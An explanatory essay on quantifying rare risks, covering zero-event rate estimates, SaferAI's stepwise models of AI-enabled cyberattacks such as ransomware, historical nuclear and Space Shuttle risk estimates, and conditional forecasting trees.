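Analysts usually estimate a rate by dividing the number of events by the number of years. If a harm has not occurred in ten years, the estimated rate is zero. The standard formula for the variance of that estimate divides the estimated rate by the number of years, so the variance is also zero. Taken literally, this would mean the analyst is certain the harm will never happen.

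It makes more sense to ask which rates could plausibly have produced ten quiet years. If events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

| True rate per year | Chance of ten years without an event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |

Ten years without an event are therefore good evidence against a rate of 0.5 a year, but a rate of 0.3, or about one event every three years, would still produce such a record one time in 20. If each event costs £10 million, the expected loss could range from almost nothing to £3 million a year. Some statisticians count the empty record as half an event, which is a reasonable convention but still an assumption. This gives a rate of 0.05 and an expected loss of £500,000 a year.

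### A ransomware attack in steps

Analysts can sometimes do better by dividing a harm into steps, because some of the steps may have a record even if the whole sequence does not. The non-profit organisation SaferAI has applied this idea to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four factors:

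Expected loss per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

One model covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk when the criminals have little or no help from AI. Nobody publishes a count of the gangs involved, so they assumed that the three largest ransomware businesses had 150 affiliates each and that five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They assumed that about 200 of these affiliates were organised groups of roughly ten people. They also assumed that 40% of the groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and locked files, and that 29% of the groups that did both broke in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. That left about ten groups.

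The main strength of this reasoning is that readers can check it, and checking it shows how uncertain the answer is. The second 40% came from the source whose figure was easiest to use. Other sources reported data theft in 83 to 96% of ransomware cases. That is a slightly different measure, but using 90% instead would double the number of groups. Murray and colleagues gave a range of one to 40 groups. For attempts per group, one method suggested 150 a year and another 350, and they settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Their central figures imply 2,000 attempts a year in total.

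To estimate the chance of success, the model divides the attack into steps such as getting in, moving through the network and locking the files. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous one had succeeded, and in the model the attack fails if any step fails.

The next task was to work out how AI would change each factor. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, had tested a method for one step, creating and installing malicious software. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts a hacking puzzle, told them it was the hardest one a language model could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed. Professional forecasters put the chance without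 AI at 25%. The experts thought the models of the time raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. They disagreed widely. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

For the full ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, using the IDEA procedure. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from their ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total loss. Each draw used only one expert's values, so that an optimist's estimate for one step was not multiplied by a pessimist's estimate for the next.

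Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too much of the experts' time. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk from AI was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

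The AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models and seemed to reduce it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to an artefact. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more even ranges than the ones they had started from. Because a few enormous losses can pull up the average of a range, cutting off the high values lowers the average, even if AI has made no difference to the attackers.

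The human experts also gave some odd answers. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer no matter how capable the AI was.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help show which risks deserve priority. Even this ranking needs care, since the same artefact could move a scenario up or down the list. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve in response. More fundamentally, the models need an existing crime to start from. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any benefit from AI still gives zero.

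The models have already helped locate disagreement. The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about how often a step would work, but much less about how many criminals would try and how much damage they would do. Better tests of AI hacking ability would do little to resolve those last two disagreements.

### Small errors at every step

If an attack has five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the true chance at each step is 0.7, the total is about 17%. A modest error at each step therefore makes the overall estimate more than five times too low. The increase from 0.5 to 0.7 is proportionally the same as one from 25% to 35%, the top of the range that the pilot's experts gave for the AI of the time. A similar gain at every step would make a five-step attack about five times as likely to succeed.

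Errors matter less when they are unrelated. If each of the five estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, some of the errors cancel, and the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about two. But experts on one panel may share a mistaken belief, for example about how much AI helps a beginner, that makes every estimate wrong in the same direction.

The steps may also depend on one another. If half of all gangs had the skill for every step and the other half for none, each step would work for 50% of gangs. An analyst who multiplied the figures for five steps would get about 3%, but half of the gangs would complete the attack. Asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, as SaferAI did, corrects this error, provided the experts picture a gang that has already got that far.

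A third danger is leaving out other ways to cause the same harm. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. A long, detailed chain can therefore make a harm look improbable because it covers only one route.

*Toward Risk Thresholds* recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones affect which. A network can include a gang's skill as a single quantity that affects several steps, so that success at an early step raises the expected chance of success later. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, but Murray and colleagues admit that theirs cannot capture every such link between steps. Adding arrows would make the model more realistic, but each one requires another estimate from experts who already have dozens to make.

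### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Engineers have used stepwise models long enough to compare some of the results with events. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low, but said the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for a combined total of roughly 500 years, so the study's figure implied only about a 2.5% chance of such an accident by that date.

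The study's estimate fits the later record better in the United States than elsewhere. American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with no other accident of that kind, and the study's figure gives about a one-in-five chance of at least one. Worldwide, reactors had run for about 14,500 years by the end of 2011, which implies 0.7 accidents. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, leaving out smaller ones at early plants and counting Fukushima's three melted cores as one event. At the study's rate, the chance of three or more was about 3%. Without Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study did not cover, the chance of at least two is above 10%. The estimate was probably several times too low, but there have been too few accidents to be sure.

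The study was better at identifying how accidents would happen. Regulators had concentrated on a large pipe suddenly breaking, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study did less well on natural disasters, which it estimated added little to the risk. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded most of the backup power supplies at once, so safety systems that had seemed independent failed together.

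Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied far more. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. He found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

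The managers' figure did not come from a careful stepwise model, so its failure is little evidence against such models. A simple count of comparable cases would have given a better estimate. Feynman reported that a safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about one in 24. Allowing for the extra care taken with a crewed vehicle, Feynman thought a rate slightly below one in 100 might be possible, but not one in 1,000.

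NASA did build stepwise models after the accident, and over the years their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly one in 80 to one in 250. Near the end of the programme, its analysts re-estimated the risk of the earliest flights using what they had learned since, and arrived at about one in ten. That fits the record reasonably well, since at that rate there was about a 27% chance of losing no more than one shuttle in the first 25 flights. It also suggests that even the engineers had been too optimistic, because they did not yet know about some of the ways a shuttle could fail.

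Stepwise estimates can also be much too pessimistic. An early calculation for the Apollo programme reportedly gave less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely. Six of the seven missions that set out to land did so, and all seven crews returned. Engineers had years to strengthen the weakest steps, and the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion by improvising. Attackers and defenders will improvise with AI too, and a fixed list of steps doesn't account for that.

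### Asking forecasters about early signs

Another way to connect a scenario with probabilities is to ask what would happen first if the world were moving towards it. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock argued for this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Scenario writers would describe several distant futures, then list events in the next year or two that would make each one more or less likely. Forecasters would estimate the chances of those events and could soon check their estimates against what happened.

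Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried this in 2020 with Foretell, a website where volunteers made forecasts. The staff began with broad questions, such as whether tension between the United States and China would grow. They divided each question into parts and chose measurable indicators for them, such as the value of US-China trade. The volunteers forecast those indicators, and the staff compared the forecasts with past trends to see whether they expected a change of direction.

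The pilot showed that a crowd could supply such forecasts and that analysts could combine them into an index of where events were heading. It was too short to show whether the index gave reliable warning. What the index measures also depends on which signs it includes. Trade might recover after a pandemic while relations between the two governments got worse, and an index that relied heavily on trade would then move in the wrong direction.

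Conditional trees help forecasters choose the signs more carefully. For each possible question, forecasters estimate the chance that the answer will be yes, then the chance of the distant outcome if it is yes and if it is no. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that most drugs in English prisons will arrive by self-flying drone in 2040, and is considering two questions about 2028.

| Question about 2028 | Chance of yes | 2040 outcome if yes | 2040 outcome if no |
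|---|---|---|---|
| Will a suitable drone sell for under £300? | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Will a newspaper report a drone over a prison? | 50% | 22% | 18% |

Both rows average out to 20%, as they must. The answer about price would change the forecast a great deal, and the newspaper report would barely change it. On the forecaster's own figures, learning the price would improve the expected Brier score for 2040 from 0.16 to 0.13, compared with an improvement of only 0.0004 from learning about the newspaper report.

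In a 2024 report, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Popular questions are fairly easy to beat, because people may choose them for being topical or fun to forecast, but the result suggests that forecasting sites could ask more useful ones.

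The test included only eight people and measured how far they expected to change their minds, not whether they would do so or would be right to. The forecasts of a 2028 outbreak give some reason to doubt such expectations, because AI's success on the virology test seems to have alarmed forecasters less than an earlier panel had expected. Researchers could test conditional trees more directly by asking the same forecasters for their long-range probability again each time a question resolves.
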